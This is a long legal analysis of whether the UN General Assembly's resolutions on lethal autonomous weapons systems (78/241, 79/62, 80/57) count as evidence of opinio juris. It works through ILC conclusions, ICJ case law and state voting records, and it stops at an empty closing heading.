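# Do UN General Assembly resolutions 78/241 and 79/62 on autonomous weapons show opinio juris?

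## When a General Assembly resolution counts as evidence of customary law

The United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241 in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and resolution 79/62 in December 2024, by 166 votes to 3. They were its first two resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human input. The question is whether these votes are evidence of opinio juris, which is a belief among states about what the law requires, permits or forbids, not about what would be wise.

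All 193 UN member states have one vote each in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on subjects like weapons are recommendations, and a state does not break the law merely by ignoring one. Treaties bind only the states that join them. Customary international law is unwritten law that binds states because they generally follow a practice and accept it as law. It binds even states that would never sign a treaty on autonomous weapons, unless they objected clearly while the rule was forming and kept objecting afterwards. So if the two resolutions helped to prove a customary rule, they would help show that states are bound by a rule the Assembly has no power to impose itself.

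### Practice and opinio juris

The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) is the usual guide to finding such rules. The Commission is a UN body of 34 legal experts who sit as individuals, not as government delegates. Five of the 16 conclusions it adopted are relevant here.

Under Conclusion 2, anyone who alleges a customary rule has to find both a general practice, meaning that states behave in a certain way widely and consistently enough, and acceptance of that practice as law, known as opinio juris. The Commission gives the example of governments rolling out red carpets for visiting heads of state. No government thinks the law requires this, so the habit creates no legal duty however regular it becomes. A conviction that something is the law, or ought to be, is also insufficient without supporting practice,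 and the Commission calls it "mere aspiration".

Under conclusion 3, practice and opinio juris each need their own evidence, so the Commission rules out simply inferring states' legal beliefs from what they do. A state that has never fielded an autonomous weapon may think such weapons illegal, or it may lack the money. The same document can still provide evidence of both elements, as long as it is assessed separately for each. For example, the Commission lists conduct in connection with resolutions, which includes voting, both as a form of practice and as a form of evidence of opinio juris. The two elements can be examined in either order. One can begin with a written text that supposedly expresses a widespread legal conviction and then look for the practice, which is the natural way to approach resolutions 78/241 and 79/62.

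Under Conclusion 9, states must follow the practice "with a sense of legal right or obligation". Courtesy, convenience and political calculation do not count. In the *Asylum* case of 1950, the International Court of Justice (the UN's principal court) refused to find a customary rule on diplomatic asylum partly because the states concerned seemed to have acted out of political expediency. When a state obeys a treaty because it has joined it, that alone does not show what the state thinks customary law requires. This matters for autonomous weapons because states already have many treaty obligations about how they fight. The belief must have "broad and representative acceptance, together with no or little objection", but the Commission does not require every state to share it.

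Conclusion 10 lists forms of evidence for opinio juris: public statements, official publications, government legal opinions, diplomatic correspondence, national court decisions, treaty provisions, and conduct in connection with resolutions. The Commission regards an express public statement that customary law permits, forbids or requires a practice as the clearest evidence. Silence can also count, but only if a state knew of the practice, had the time and ability to react, and faced circumstances that called for a reaction. All of these materials can also show that a state does not accept a rule.

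### What a resolution can prove

Conclusion 12 deals with resolutions directly, in three steps:

1. A resolution "cannot, of itself, create a rule of customary international law".
2. A resolution may provide evidence for determining whether a customary rule exists and what it contains, or it may contribute to the rule's development.
3. A provision in a resolution may reflect a customary rule, if someone establishes that the provision corresponds to a general practice that states accept as law.

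The first step holds even for a whole series of resolutions. The Commission says there is no "instant custom". Under the second step, a resolution can help show that a rule already exists, or it can help a rule develop by prompting states to act in line with it or by consolidating an emerging rule. The third step is about a *provision*. A resolution may restate settled law in one paragraph and ask for a report in the next, so we learn little from judging the resolution as a whole.

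The Commission adds that a provision cannot be evidence of a customary rule where practice is "absent, different or inconsistent". This could make a customary rule on autonomous weapons hard to prove, because the weapons have a short history. A resolution might still show opinio juris, or what states believe the law to be, even if nobody has yet shown the practice that a customary rule also requires.

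The Commission's commentary gives several tests for whether a resolution shows such a belief, starting with the resolution's precise wording. A resolution is most useful as evidence when it purports to declare an existing rule. References to international law matter, as does the choice or avoidance of particular terms. One has to read both the preambular paragraphs, which open a resolution and give its reasons and context, and the numbered operative paragraphs, in which the Assembly decides, requests or urges something.

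How the Assembly adopted the text also matters, because the negotiations can show whether delegates thought they were writing down law or making a political bargain. The Commission observes that resolutions generally get less legal review than treaties, which is a reason not to read too much into each verb.

The Commission calls the size of the majority and any negative votes or abstentions "critical", but sets no threshold. It considers that resolutions with negative votes or abstentions are unlikely to count as reflecting customary law, and that disagreement over one aspect of a text may show a lack of general acceptance of at least that aspect.

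Finally, the reasons states gave for their votes matter, especially those in explanations of vote, the statements in which states explain their votes on the record. States often vote for reasons unrelated to law, and the tally doesn't show which reasons they had. A state may vote yes because it believes the resolution reflects existing law, because it wants the resolution's content to become law, or because it wants to avoid annoying the sponsors.

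### The tests in court

General Assembly resolutions do sometimes count as evidence of customary law. In February 2019, the International Court of Justice gave its advisory opinion on the Chagos Archipelago, which the United Kingdom had detached from its colony Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. The General Assembly had asked whether the decolonization of Mauritius was lawfully completed, and the answer depended partly on whether customary law already included a right to self-determination in the 1960s. The Court relied heavily on resolution 1514 (XV), the Assembly's 1960 declaration on independence for colonial countries and peoples. It acknowledged that the resolution was formally a recommendation but found that it declared a customary right, given its content and the conditions of its adoption.

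The resolution stated plainly that all peoples have the right to self-determination, and the Court described this wording as normative. The Assembly had adopted the text by 89 votes to none, with 9 abstentions, and none of the states taking part had contested that the right existed. State practice also supported the right. Eighteen countries became independent in 1960 alone, and another 28 territories followed during the decade.

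On a strict reading of the Commission's commentary, nine abstentions should have weakened resolution 1514 (XV) as evidence. They had little effect because some of the abstaining states had explained that they were worried about the time it would take to put the right into effect. A state's reasons for its vote can therefore change how much the vote proves, presumably in either direction, so a yes vote with a legal reservation would prove less than a plain yes. Resolution 1514 (XV) was an unusually easy case, since few resolutions combine such categorical wording with no votes against and so much matching practice.

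In the other leading case, decided in 1986, Nicaragua accused the United States of using force against it, including by supporting armed rebels. A US reservation to the Court's jurisdiction kept the judges from applying the UN Charter directly, so they had to ask whether customary law also prohibits the use of force. They held that one could deduce opinio juris, "with all due caution", from the attitude of states towards certain General Assembly resolutions, mainly resolution 2625 (XXV), the 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states. The Court reasoned that consent to such a text "may be understood as an acceptance of the validity of the rule", a passage that the International Law Commission quotes in its commentary.

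The Court's inference of opinio juris from states' consent to the 1970 declaration is strong, and it is probably the best authority for anyone arguing that resolutions 78/241 and 79/62 are evidence of customary law. But the inference depends on the kind of text. The 1970 declaration laid down principles of international law and said so in its title, whereas a state that votes to ask the Secretary-General for a report has accepted only that there should be a report. The Court also said that practice had to confirm the opinio juris it had found.

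### Too restrictive, or rightly cautious?

Governments and members of the International Law Commission argued over conclusion 12 before it became final, and much of the argument was about the words "in certain circumstances." In May 2018 Sir Michael Wood, the Special Rapporteur who had prepared the drafts, suggested to the Commission that resolutions "may, in certain circumstances," provide evidence. He took the phrase from the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons and wanted to stress that resolutions call for caution.

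Singapore and the United States had both asked for this change in written comments, which are compiled in the International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law* (2018). The United States gave mostly practical reasons. The Assembly adopted 329 resolutions in its seventy-first session alone, many after minimal debate. Delegations have limited capacity, so they may vote on political grounds without analysing the law, or support a resolution despite disagreeing with a legal statement in it. Not every state explains its vote, and the explanations can be hard to find years later. Belarus argued that even a resolution passed by consensus may only show that most states were not interested.

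Several members of the International Law Commission thought the extra words went too far. Georg Nolte said that "may" already covered the point and that the addition risked creating uncertainty. Marja Lehto worried that the double qualification would convey hesitation about the role of international organizations. Carlos Argüello Gómez complained that the new wording would give Assembly resolutions no more value than the writings of unidentified scholars. At an earlier meeting, Charles Jalloh had objected to what he saw as efforts to downplay resolutions, and had agreed with Algeria and Egypt that resolutions of universal bodies like the Assembly were likely to have special importance.

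Aniruddha Rajput reminded the International Law Commission that in the 1960s and 1970s developing states had insisted that nearly all Assembly resolutions had value as customary law, while legal writers tried to reduce them to mere exhortation. Newer and poorer states hold a majority in the Assembly, so the weight given to its resolutions affects how much those states can shape the law. Rajput argued that the Court had treated a resolution *as* customary law in the Nicaragua case, and that calling resolutions only evidence demoted them.

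This seems too strong as a reading of the judgment, since the Court drew opinio juris from how states regarded the resolution and then looked to practice for confirmation. Rajput has a better point about how the Court tends to work. Judge Gaja, a member of the Court, observed that it often relies on an authoritative text, sometimes an Assembly declaration, rather than thoroughly analysing what states think. Marcelo Vázquez-Bermúdez quoted his observation to the International Law Commission.

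The Commission left the phrase "in certain circumstances" out of the conclusion but kept most of the substance Wood wanted in the commentary. There it explains that "may" warns that not all resolutions serve as evidence, and it quotes the Court's use of the phrase. The camps also differed less in practice than the debate suggests. New Zealand thought that clear and widely supported declarations can be "compelling evidence of opinio juris", but it agreed that they create no customary law without matching practice.

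The conclusions themselves are not binding. They are annexed to resolution 73/203, the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019), in which the Assembly "takes note" of them and brings them to the attention of states and of everyone who may have to identify customary rules. The International Law Commission had recommended that the Assembly "commend" them to states' attention, but the Assembly chose more neutral wording. The Assembly's legal committee passed the draft without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Sixth Committee* (2018). By the Commission's own tests, taking note of the conclusions without a vote is weak evidence that states accept them as law. New Zealand's description of them as a useful practical guide with no normative character of their own seems about right.

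The guide's authority comes from the Court decisions it is based on and from how states received it. According to Wood's summary to the International Law Commission, states raised no serious concerns about conclusions 2 and 3 and generally welcomed conclusion 12. This evidence of support is a little thin, though. Jalloh pointed out to the Commission that only 16 states had sent written comments, none of them African, although more had spoken in the Assembly's legal committee.

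### Three claims about autonomous weapons

Opinio juris is always about a particular rule, so whether the two resolutions show it has to be assessed separately for each of three claims. A state can accept one of these claims while rejecting another.

The *applicability claim* is that existing international law applies to autonomous weapons. It is the least demanding claim because it adds no new duty. When a state affirms it, it is hard to tell whether the state has customary law in mind or only the treaties it has already joined.

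The *compliance claim* is that states must not use any weapon that they cannot use in line with international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war. This is a prohibition, and the International Law Commission notes that prohibitions often involve little visible practice apart from inaction. Much then depends on whether states refrain because they believe the law requires it.

The *human control claim* is that international law requires humans to keep control over the use of force. A government could want such a rule and vote for every text that supports it while believing that it does not exist yet.

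## What the resolutions on autonomous weapons say

Almost all the legal-sounding language in resolutions 78/241 and 79/62 is in the preambles. In the operative paragraphs, the General Assembly asks for reports, arranges meetings and sets its own agenda, but doesn't tell states how they may or may not use autonomous weapons. This doesn't rule out opinio juris, because the International Law Commission's tests cover preambles too, but any case for it has to rest on a few sentences.

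The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions 78/241 in 2023, 79/62 in 2024 and 80/57 in 2025, all titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

| Claim | 78/241 (2023) | 79/62 (2024) | 80/57 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Preamble: "Affirming" that international law "applies to" the weapons | Preamble: "Affirming" that it "applies in relation to" them; criminal law added | As in 2024, but without criminal law |
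| Compliance | Nothing | Preamble: "Reaffirming" that a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law "must not be used" | As in 2024 |
| Human control | Operative part: the role of humans is a topic for states' views | Preamble: "Stressing the importance of the role of humans" | As in 2024 |

### The 2023 text

Resolution 78/241 has nine preambular paragraphs and four operative ones. In the first preambular paragraph, the UN General Assembly affirms that international law, in particular the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, "applies to autonomous weapons systems". This is the resolution's only statement about what the law is. The word "legal" appears only in lists, next to words like "ethical" and "technological", that describe the kinds of concerns the weapons raise or the perspectives from which people discuss them. The Assembly can affirm that the law applies and still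 treat the legal problems as a subject for discussion, because states can agree that a body of law covers a weapon without agreeing on what that law requires.

In much of the remaining preamble, the Assembly expresses concern about an arms race and about weapons reaching non-state groups, and thanks the hosts of various conferences. It also recognizes that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances, which would be odd in a text meant to outlaw the weapons.

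In the operative part, the Assembly stresses the "urgent need" to address the challenges. It asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views and report on them, and to invite views from others, including the Red Cross, scientists and industry. It also puts the subject on the next year's agenda. "The role of humans in the use of force" comes up only as one of the topics in the request for states' views. That request isn't evidence that states thought there was a rule, but it doesn't prove they thought there was none, since one can ask for views on a settled rule.

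According to the *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), Egypt's representative insisted after voting for the draft that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people. This is much more definite than the Assembly's text, which states no such requirement.

### What the Assembly added in 2024

Resolution 79/62 is far longer, with sixteen preambular paragraphs and twelve operative ones. In the preamble, the General Assembly added international criminal law to the paragraph on applicable law and added two paragraphs, one on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and one on the role of humans.

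The operative part is again about process. Its main decision is to hold two days of open informal consultations in New York in 2025 to discuss the Secretary-General's report. The Assembly also urges the Group of Governmental Experts, the consensus-based group that discusses these weapons in Geneva, to finish its work "preferably by the end of 2025". The Assembly does use the word "required", but it applies the word to "a comprehensive and inclusive approach" to the challenges.

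In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), Stop Killer Robots complained that, during negotiations, a few highly militarised states had demanded changes that greatly narrowed the text. Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2024) attributes the two-day limit to a push by states that opposed talks outside Geneva. Both groups want a treaty, so they have reason to be disappointed, but their accounts fit the text. The accounts suggest that states bargained politically over where to talk and for how long. Neither describes a dispute over the paragraphs on applicability and compliance, perhaps because delegates found those paragraphs uncontroversial or cared more about the forum.

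Neither resolution contains the words "human control", prohibits autonomous weapons as a class, or defines them. The titles refer to *lethal* autonomous weapons systems, but the applicability paragraphs omit "lethal". Two governments could therefore vote for the same sentence with different weapons in mind, one thinking of existing air defences and the other only of future machines that nobody supervises. This ambiguity does little to weaken the applicability and compliance claims, which would hold for any weapon. It weakens the human control claim more, because a state can hardly accept a special rule for a category of weapons without some idea of what belongs in it.

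### Applicability

The applicability paragraph is the closest thing in 78/241 to a declaration of existing law. "Affirming" means asserting that something is so, and "applies" is in the present tense. When the Assembly "notes" something, it expresses neither approval nor disapproval, as it confirmed in a 2001 decision. The International Law Commission warned against reading too much into single verbs, but the difference between affirming and noting seems large enough to matter.

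In 79/62 the UN General Assembly changed "applies to" into "applies in relation to". One possible reason is that international law binds states and people, not machines, and the new phrase avoids implying that the weapon itself has legal duties. The Assembly may also have chosen a looser phrase so that more delegations could accept it. Either way, it still affirms that the law covers these weapons. The resolution also added criminal law, which was a more substantial change because individuals stand trial for war crimes under that law. This raises the question of who would answer for an attack when a machine selected the target.

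It's less clear that the paragraph is about *customary* law, a term neither resolution uses. The UN Charter is a treaty, and humanitarian law and human rights law are partly treaty law and partly custom. But the Assembly refers to international law in general and doesn't limit the statement to the parties to any treaty, so it's more natural to read the statement as including custom.

The paragraph is decent evidence that states believe the law covers autonomous weapons. But this was not a very bold belief, because the International Court of Justice had already found in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that humanitarian law applies to all kinds of weapons, including future ones. A government that disagreed would have to argue that a weapon is exempt from the law because it is new.

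### Compliance with humanitarian law

The compliance paragraph of 79/62 has the strongest wording in either resolution. In it, the UN General Assembly reaffirms that any weapon that "cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law must not be used". This is a prohibition on whoever might use the weapon. By "reaffirming" the rule, the Assembly presented it as one that already existed, which is what the International Law Commission looks for in a resolution that might show opinio juris. The Assembly was not repeating its own earlier resolution on these weapons, because 78/241 has no such sentence.

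The rule adds very little. If humanitarian law is binding at all, a state bound by it may not use a weapon that it cannot use without breaking that law. The 1996 opinion also contains a more specific version, that states must never use weapons that are incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets. The phrase "any weapon, including autonomous weapons systems" also suggests that the rule adds little, because it places autonomous weapons under a general rule instead of making a rule for them.

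The rule is also narrow. Taken literally, "cannot be used in compliance" covers only weapons that have no lawful use. A machine that could not tell a soldier from a farmer might still be lawful against warships on an empty stretch of sea, and a state could cite that use to justify keeping it. A broader reading would also forbid using a weapon in any setting where it would break the law, but states already have to refrain from unlawful attacks with any weapon. On both readings, the rule restricts only use, so it doesn't stop a state from developing, buying or selling autonomous weapons. It also doesn't specify who decides whether a weapon can comply, or how.

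The paragraph may well show opinio juris, but for a rule that hardly anyone doubted. It does not prove that states regard autonomous weapons as illegal, since a government that believes its own systems can comply with humanitarian law could vote for it without conceding anything.

### The role of humans

The human control claim depends on one paragraph of 79/62, in which the UN General Assembly stresses "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force". If the paragraph ended there, it would be hard to get any law out of it. But the Assembly goes on to give the purpose of that role, which is "to ensure responsibility and accountability and for States to comply with international law". This allows an argument that the paragraph implies a duty:

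1. States have to comply with international law when they use force.
2. According to the Assembly, humans have to play a role for states to comply.
3. A duty to reach a result includes a duty to use whatever means are indispensable for reaching it.
4. So states have a legal duty to keep humans in that role.

The second step goes further than the text. The Assembly calls the role of humans important, but something can be important for obeying the law without being necessary. Accurate maps are important for sparing civilians, but we wouldn't conclude that international law contains a rule on maps.

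The rest of 79/62 also counts against the argument. The Assembly recalls "the importance of comprehensive and inclusive discussions" and highlights "the importance of international cooperation and capacity-building", and presumably nobody takes these phrases to express legal duties. The drafters knew how to express a duty, since they wrote "must not be used" eight paragraphs before the one on the role of humans, but they chose softer words in that later paragraph.

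The part about accountability is harder to dismiss. A court cannot put a machine on trial, so if someone has to answer for every use of force, a human must be involved in each one. But that human could be the commander who launched the weapon and had no control over which targets it then struck. "Role" is vague enough to cover an engineer who writes the targeting software, an officer who decides where to send the weapon, or an operator who approves each strike. States that disagree about which of these the law requires could all vote for the paragraph.

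In the month the Assembly adopted 79/62, Article 36 reported that the experts in Geneva were working on a draft that would prohibit the use of weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The resolution uses none of this more precise language. The omission doesn't show that states rejected the idea. According to Stop Killer Robots, the sponsors took care to write a resolution that would support the Geneva talks, so they may have wanted to leave the details to the experts there. Still, the International Law Commission counts the avoidance of particular terms as relevant, and it is hard to treat a vote for 79/62 as acceptance of a phrase that states were still negotiating in Geneva.

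The Assembly's disarmament committee has used much firmer language about artificial intelligence in the command systems of nuclear weapons. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints a draft resolution on the subject from October 2025. Its first operative paragraph "demands" that "human control and oversight is maintained" over those systems. The 2024 paragraph on autonomous weapons does not contain the words "human control", is not in the operative part and has no verb that tells states to do something. Even the draft's firmer wording makes a demand rather than stating existing law.

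People who want a ban don't necessarily think that one already exists. Human Rights Watch (2024) took the vote on 79/62 as a sign that states urgently need to negotiate a new treaty banning the weapons. In the preamble, the Assembly notes the Secretary-General's calls for a "legally binding instrument" without endorsing them. States sometimes write treaties to confirm rules they already accept, so neither fact refutes the human control claim, but both fit better with the view that the rule does not exist yet.

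### How the wording moved after 2024

In resolution 80/57 of December 2025, the UN General Assembly kept the compliance paragraph and the paragraph on the role of humans word for word. This makes both look less like accidents of one year's drafting, but only slightly, because diplomats normally copy the previous year's preamble. After another year of talks, the sponsors still hadn't turned "importance" into a requirement.

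The applicability paragraph no longer mentions international criminal law. Legally this changes little, because the list begins with "including" and was never complete. The omission does not show that states now think criminal law does not apply to a commander who commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon. But anyone citing the resolutions for the applicability of criminal law can rely only on the 2024 text.

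The operative part shrank to four paragraphs. In the third, the Assembly calls on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty behind the Geneva talks, to work towards completing a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". This goes further than 79/62, in which the Assembly only called on the experts to fulfil their mandate. It also suggests that most of the specific rules are still unwritten. Austria, which introduced the draft, told the committee that *establishing* a legal framework with clear red lines remained a priority. The Assembly also softened its account of the Secretary-General's position, from calls "to urgently conclude" negotiations in 2024 to calls "to commence" them in 2025.

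Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that the Assembly's disarmament committee returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026. By then the more detailed drafting was happening in Geneva. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the draft before the experts that September combined prohibitions and regulations and emphasized the role of humans. A few days later the group agreed on a set of elements "without prejudging its nature", in the words of the chair of a follow-up meeting (United Nations transcript, 2026). "Its" refers to the future instrument, which might or might not be legally binding, so a state could accept the elements without accepting that any of them is already law.

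## How states voted and what the margins can show

Every member state can vote on each draft twice, once in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and again in the plenary session of the full General Assembly, which adopts the resolution.

| Vote | Yes | No | Abstain | Did not vote | Yes share of votes recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 92.7% |
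| 2023, plenary (78/241) | 152 | 4 | 11 | 26 | 91.0% |
| 2024, First Committee | 161 | 3 | 13 | 16 | 91.0% |
| 2024, plenary (79/62) | 166 | 3 | 15 | 9 | 90.2% |
| 2025, First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 | 24 | 92.3% |
| 2025, plenary (80/57) | 164 | 6 | 7 | 16 | 92.7% |

Stop Killer Robots reports that 163 states supported the next text in the First Committee in autumn 2026. That was seven more than in the committee vote the year before.

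These majorities are about as large as the 90.8% that voted for resolution 1514 (XV), the declaration on colonial peoples discussed in the Chagos case. But no state voted against that resolution, while three to six states voted against each resolution on autonomous weapons.

### Where the extra votes came from

The Assembly adopted 78/241 on the Friday before Christmas, and 26 states did not vote. Their absence probably explains why the resolution got twelve fewer yes votes than the draft had received in committee seven weeks earlier. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023* (2023), a tally by a disarmament monitoring group, shows that yes votes for a text on verifying nuclear disarmament also fell between the committee and Assembly votes, from 175 to 167, although no state opposed it either time.

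In 2024 only nine states did not vote, and yes votes rose from 152 to 166. The UN General Assembly's published roll-calls show that, of the 26 states that did not vote in 2023, 17 voted yes the next year, nine of them African and most of the rest small island states. Fiji abstained, and the other eight again did not vote. Mali moved from no to yes, and Madagascar, Niger and the United Arab Emirates moved from abstention to yes.

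Seven states went the other way, from yes to abstention: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Ukraine and Nicaragua. So among the states that recorded a position in both years, support fell from 152 to 149.

Human Rights Watch (2024) described the result as "wide and growing state support". Support was wide, but it grew because turnout rose. A government that did not vote in 2023 and voted yes in 2024 may have held the same view all along. The new votes still have some value as evidence, because the International Law Commission asks for acceptance that is representative as well as broad, and many states in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific did not vote in 2023.

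### Who opposed and who abstained

Russia and Belarus voted against all three resolutions, and China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained on all three. North Korea abstained in 2023 and has voted no since. Israel and Syria abstained in 2023 and 2024, and Israel voted no in 2025.

India was one of the four states that voted no in 2023, along with Russia, Belarus and Mali, but it abstained in 2024. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* does not list India, Ukraine, Romania or the three Baltic states among those voting no or abstaining in 2025, so each either voted yes or did not vote. Poland abstained again that year.

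NATO's eastern members split in the UN General Assembly's 2024 roll-call vote. Bulgaria, Czechia, Finland, Hungary and Slovakia all voted yes, and Finland has a longer border with Russia than any NATO member that abstained.

The biggest change came in 2025, when the United States voted no after supporting both earlier resolutions. Burundi also went from yes to no, and Argentina from yes to abstention. The number of no votes doubled to six, but the share of yes votes rose because abstentions fell by more than half.

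The US vote is weak evidence that Washington had changed its mind about the law on autonomous weapons, because the United States voted against many disarmament texts in autumn 2025. In 2023 and 2024, the Assembly had adopted its yearly text on preventing an arms race in outer space without a vote. In 2025, the United States asked for a vote on it, and only the United States and Israel voted against. The United States also opposed a general text on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5.

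### The votes on single paragraphs

States can ask for a separate vote on a paragraph before the vote on the whole text. These votes are better evidence of states' legal views than the overall result, since a state that dislikes the choice of forum can reject the resolution and still accept its statement of the law.

The claim that existing international law applies to autonomous weapons was in the first preambular paragraph of 78/241. The plenary kept that paragraph by 139 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Russia probably did not cast the single vote against it. In committee, the Russian delegate announced that Russia would oppose four other paragraphs and abstain on the rest of those put to a vote (UN General Assembly, 2023). He also said in that speech that international law "fully applies" to these weapons, so Russia's abstention on the first paragraph can hardly have expressed doubt about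 its content.

The preambular paragraphs with the most opposition in 2023 were the sixth, which referred to human rights (five votes against), and the seventh, which acknowledged regional conferences on the weapons (four against).

For 79/62, the tallies in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) go by paragraph number, and matching them to the three claims takes some inference:

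- **Applicability** was probably the second preambular paragraph, as it was in the 2025 draft before the UN General Assembly. The second paragraph passed by 145 votes to 1, with 10 abstentions.
- **Compliance**, the claim that a weapon which cannot be used lawfully must not be used, comes right after applicability in the summary in United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. If the resolution has the same order, compliance was the third paragraph, which passed by 149 votes to 0, with 9 abstentions.
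- **The role of humans** comes eight paragraphs after compliance, which would make it the eleventh. That one passed by 148 votes to 0, with 11 abstentions.

The conclusion would hold even if this numbering were wrong, because every preambular paragraph that the plenary voted on separately in 2024 received at least 138 votes in favour and no more than five against.

In 2025 the paragraph affirming that international law applies passed by 147 votes to 0, with 9 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). None of the six states that opposed the resolution as a whole, including Russia, Israel and the United States, voted against that paragraph. They were more opposed to the third operative paragraph, on the Geneva work and future negotiations, which passed by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions.

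This pattern supports the applicability claim, because the International Law Commission's tests apply to each provision separately and states disagreed mostly about process. It probably supports the compliance claim equally well.

Paragraph votes call for caution, partly because fewer states take part in them. While 184 states recorded a position on 79/62 as a whole, only 156 did so on its second preambular paragraph. States can also easily vote for a paragraph that demands nothing. If none opposed the paragraph on the role of humans, that may be because its wording was soft enough for every state to accept.

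### The nuclear weapons resolutions

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice had to decide whether a long series of Assembly resolutions showed that states considered the use of these weapons illegal. The resolutions were strongly worded. In the first, resolution 1653 (XVI) of 1961, the Assembly declared that using nuclear weapons violates the UN Charter. It passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions, so just over half of the states that recorded a position supported it.

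In paragraphs 70 to 73 of the opinion, the Court accepted that a series of resolutions may show opinio juris developing gradually. But states had adopted several of the resolutions in question with "substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions". The Court concluded that the resolutions were a sign of deep concern but still fell short of establishing opinio juris.

The Court then noted that in 1961 the Assembly had applied general rules of customary law to nuclear weapons. If a specific rule against nuclear weapons had existed, the Court reasoned, the Assembly could simply have referred to it. Finally, the Court noted that large majorities asked every year for a convention banning the use of nuclear weapons. It took this as evidence of a *desire* for a ban, and said that continued reliance on nuclear deterrence was holding back the "nascent" opinio juris.

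The resolutions on autonomous weapons passed by much wider margins than the nuclear resolutions, but they do not declare the weapons illegal. The Assembly still votes each year on a resolution about a convention to prohibit the use of nuclear weapons. In 2024 it passed by 121 votes to 49, with 12 abstentions. That is 66% of the votes recorded, compared with 90% for 79/62. The Court would have needed another reason to reject the nuclear resolutions if they had received as much support as 79/62, but 79/62 would presumably have lost many of its votes if it had been worded like resolution 1653.

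Votes at the December 2025 meeting where the Assembly adopted 80/57 give some evidence of this trade-off. That resolution called the role of humans important. A text demanding human control and oversight over the command systems of nuclear weapons got much less support, passing by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, or 69% of the votes recorded. The comparison isn't clean, because nuclear-armed states and their allies often resist Assembly texts on nuclear weapons whatever they contain. France, the United Kingdom and the United States all voted no, even though they had publicly committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

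The Court's argument about general rules also counts against the human control claim. By the Court's reasoning, the Assembly's use of a general rule in the compliance paragraph of 79/62 suggests that it knew of no special rule on autonomous weapons. This inference is weak on its own, since people sometimes restate a general rule for emphasis even when a specific one exists. But the sponsors of 79/62 wanted strong rules on these weapons and would have had good reason to mention a specific rule if one existed.

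### Do the leading developers count for more?

A majority of 166 states looks less impressive if it excludes the states that build the weapons. This concern has a legal basis in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, on the seabed boundaries between Germany and its neighbours. The International Court of Justice said there that the practice behind a new customary rule should include that of states "whose interests are specially affected".

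The International Committee of the Red Cross applied this idea to weapons in its 2005 study of customary humanitarian law. For a rule on blinding lasers, the specially affected states included those developing the weapons, even though other states might suffer from their use.

On this view, the votes on autonomous weapons are weaker evidence than they seem. Human Rights Watch says that many of the states that opposed 79/62 or abstained on it have invested heavily in military AI. It also says that India, Israel, Russia and the United States repeatedly blocked treaty proposals in Geneva. Three of those four voted against 80/57, and China abstained. But France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, which are also developers, voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, as did the United States.

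The main objection is that owning a weapon is a strange test of who is affected by it. In his dissent from the nuclear weapons opinion, Judge Shahabuddeen argued that the test should be the consequences of using the weapon, and that a weapon able to destroy all states affects all of them equally. His argument applies only partly to autonomous weapons, which are unlikely to destroy every state, but a country where others might use them has at least as much at stake as a country that exports them. Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2018 that a coherent version of the doctrine would give states of the Global South at least as much influence over custom as those of the Global North.

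Giving more weight to big arms producers' views in customary law would also create a practical problem, because it would give these states a second way to stop rules that most other states want. They can already weaken a treaty by withholding their consent. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakened outcome in Geneva that November to opposition from countries like the United States and Russia.

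The International Law Commission took a middle position by discussing specially affected states in its commentary but not in its conclusions. The commentary treats their participation as an indispensable factor in deciding whether a *practice* is general enough, but adds that the term does not refer to how powerful a state is. Its examples include both countries that export capital and countries that receive investment. By analogy, both the states that develop autonomous weapons and the states likely to be targeted with them would be specially affected. Ukraine, which builds increasingly autonomous drones and has to defend itself against Russian ones, would qualify on either ground, and it abstained in 2024.

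This dispute matters little for the applicability claim, because no developer voted against that paragraph in 2025. It matters far more for the human control claim, because a rule requiring human control would restrict the developers directly. The practice would be hard to call general while several of them did not take part in it.

### Persistent objectors

Even if a customary rule on human control did form, it might not bind states that had objected from the start and kept objecting. Under the International Law Commission's Conclusion 15, they must also have made their objection known to other states. This exception does not apply to peremptory norms, the few rules from which states may never depart, such as the ban on genocide.

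Russia's three votes against the resolutions would not by themselves make it a persistent objector. A no vote on a text that is largely about where to hold talks is not a clear objection to a legal rule, so Russia would have to say that it rejects the rule. The United States would find it harder to rely on its votes because it supported the first two resolutions. No state can use the persistent objector exception to escape existing humanitarian law, because the time for objecting to those rules has passed.

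### Momentum towards a treaty

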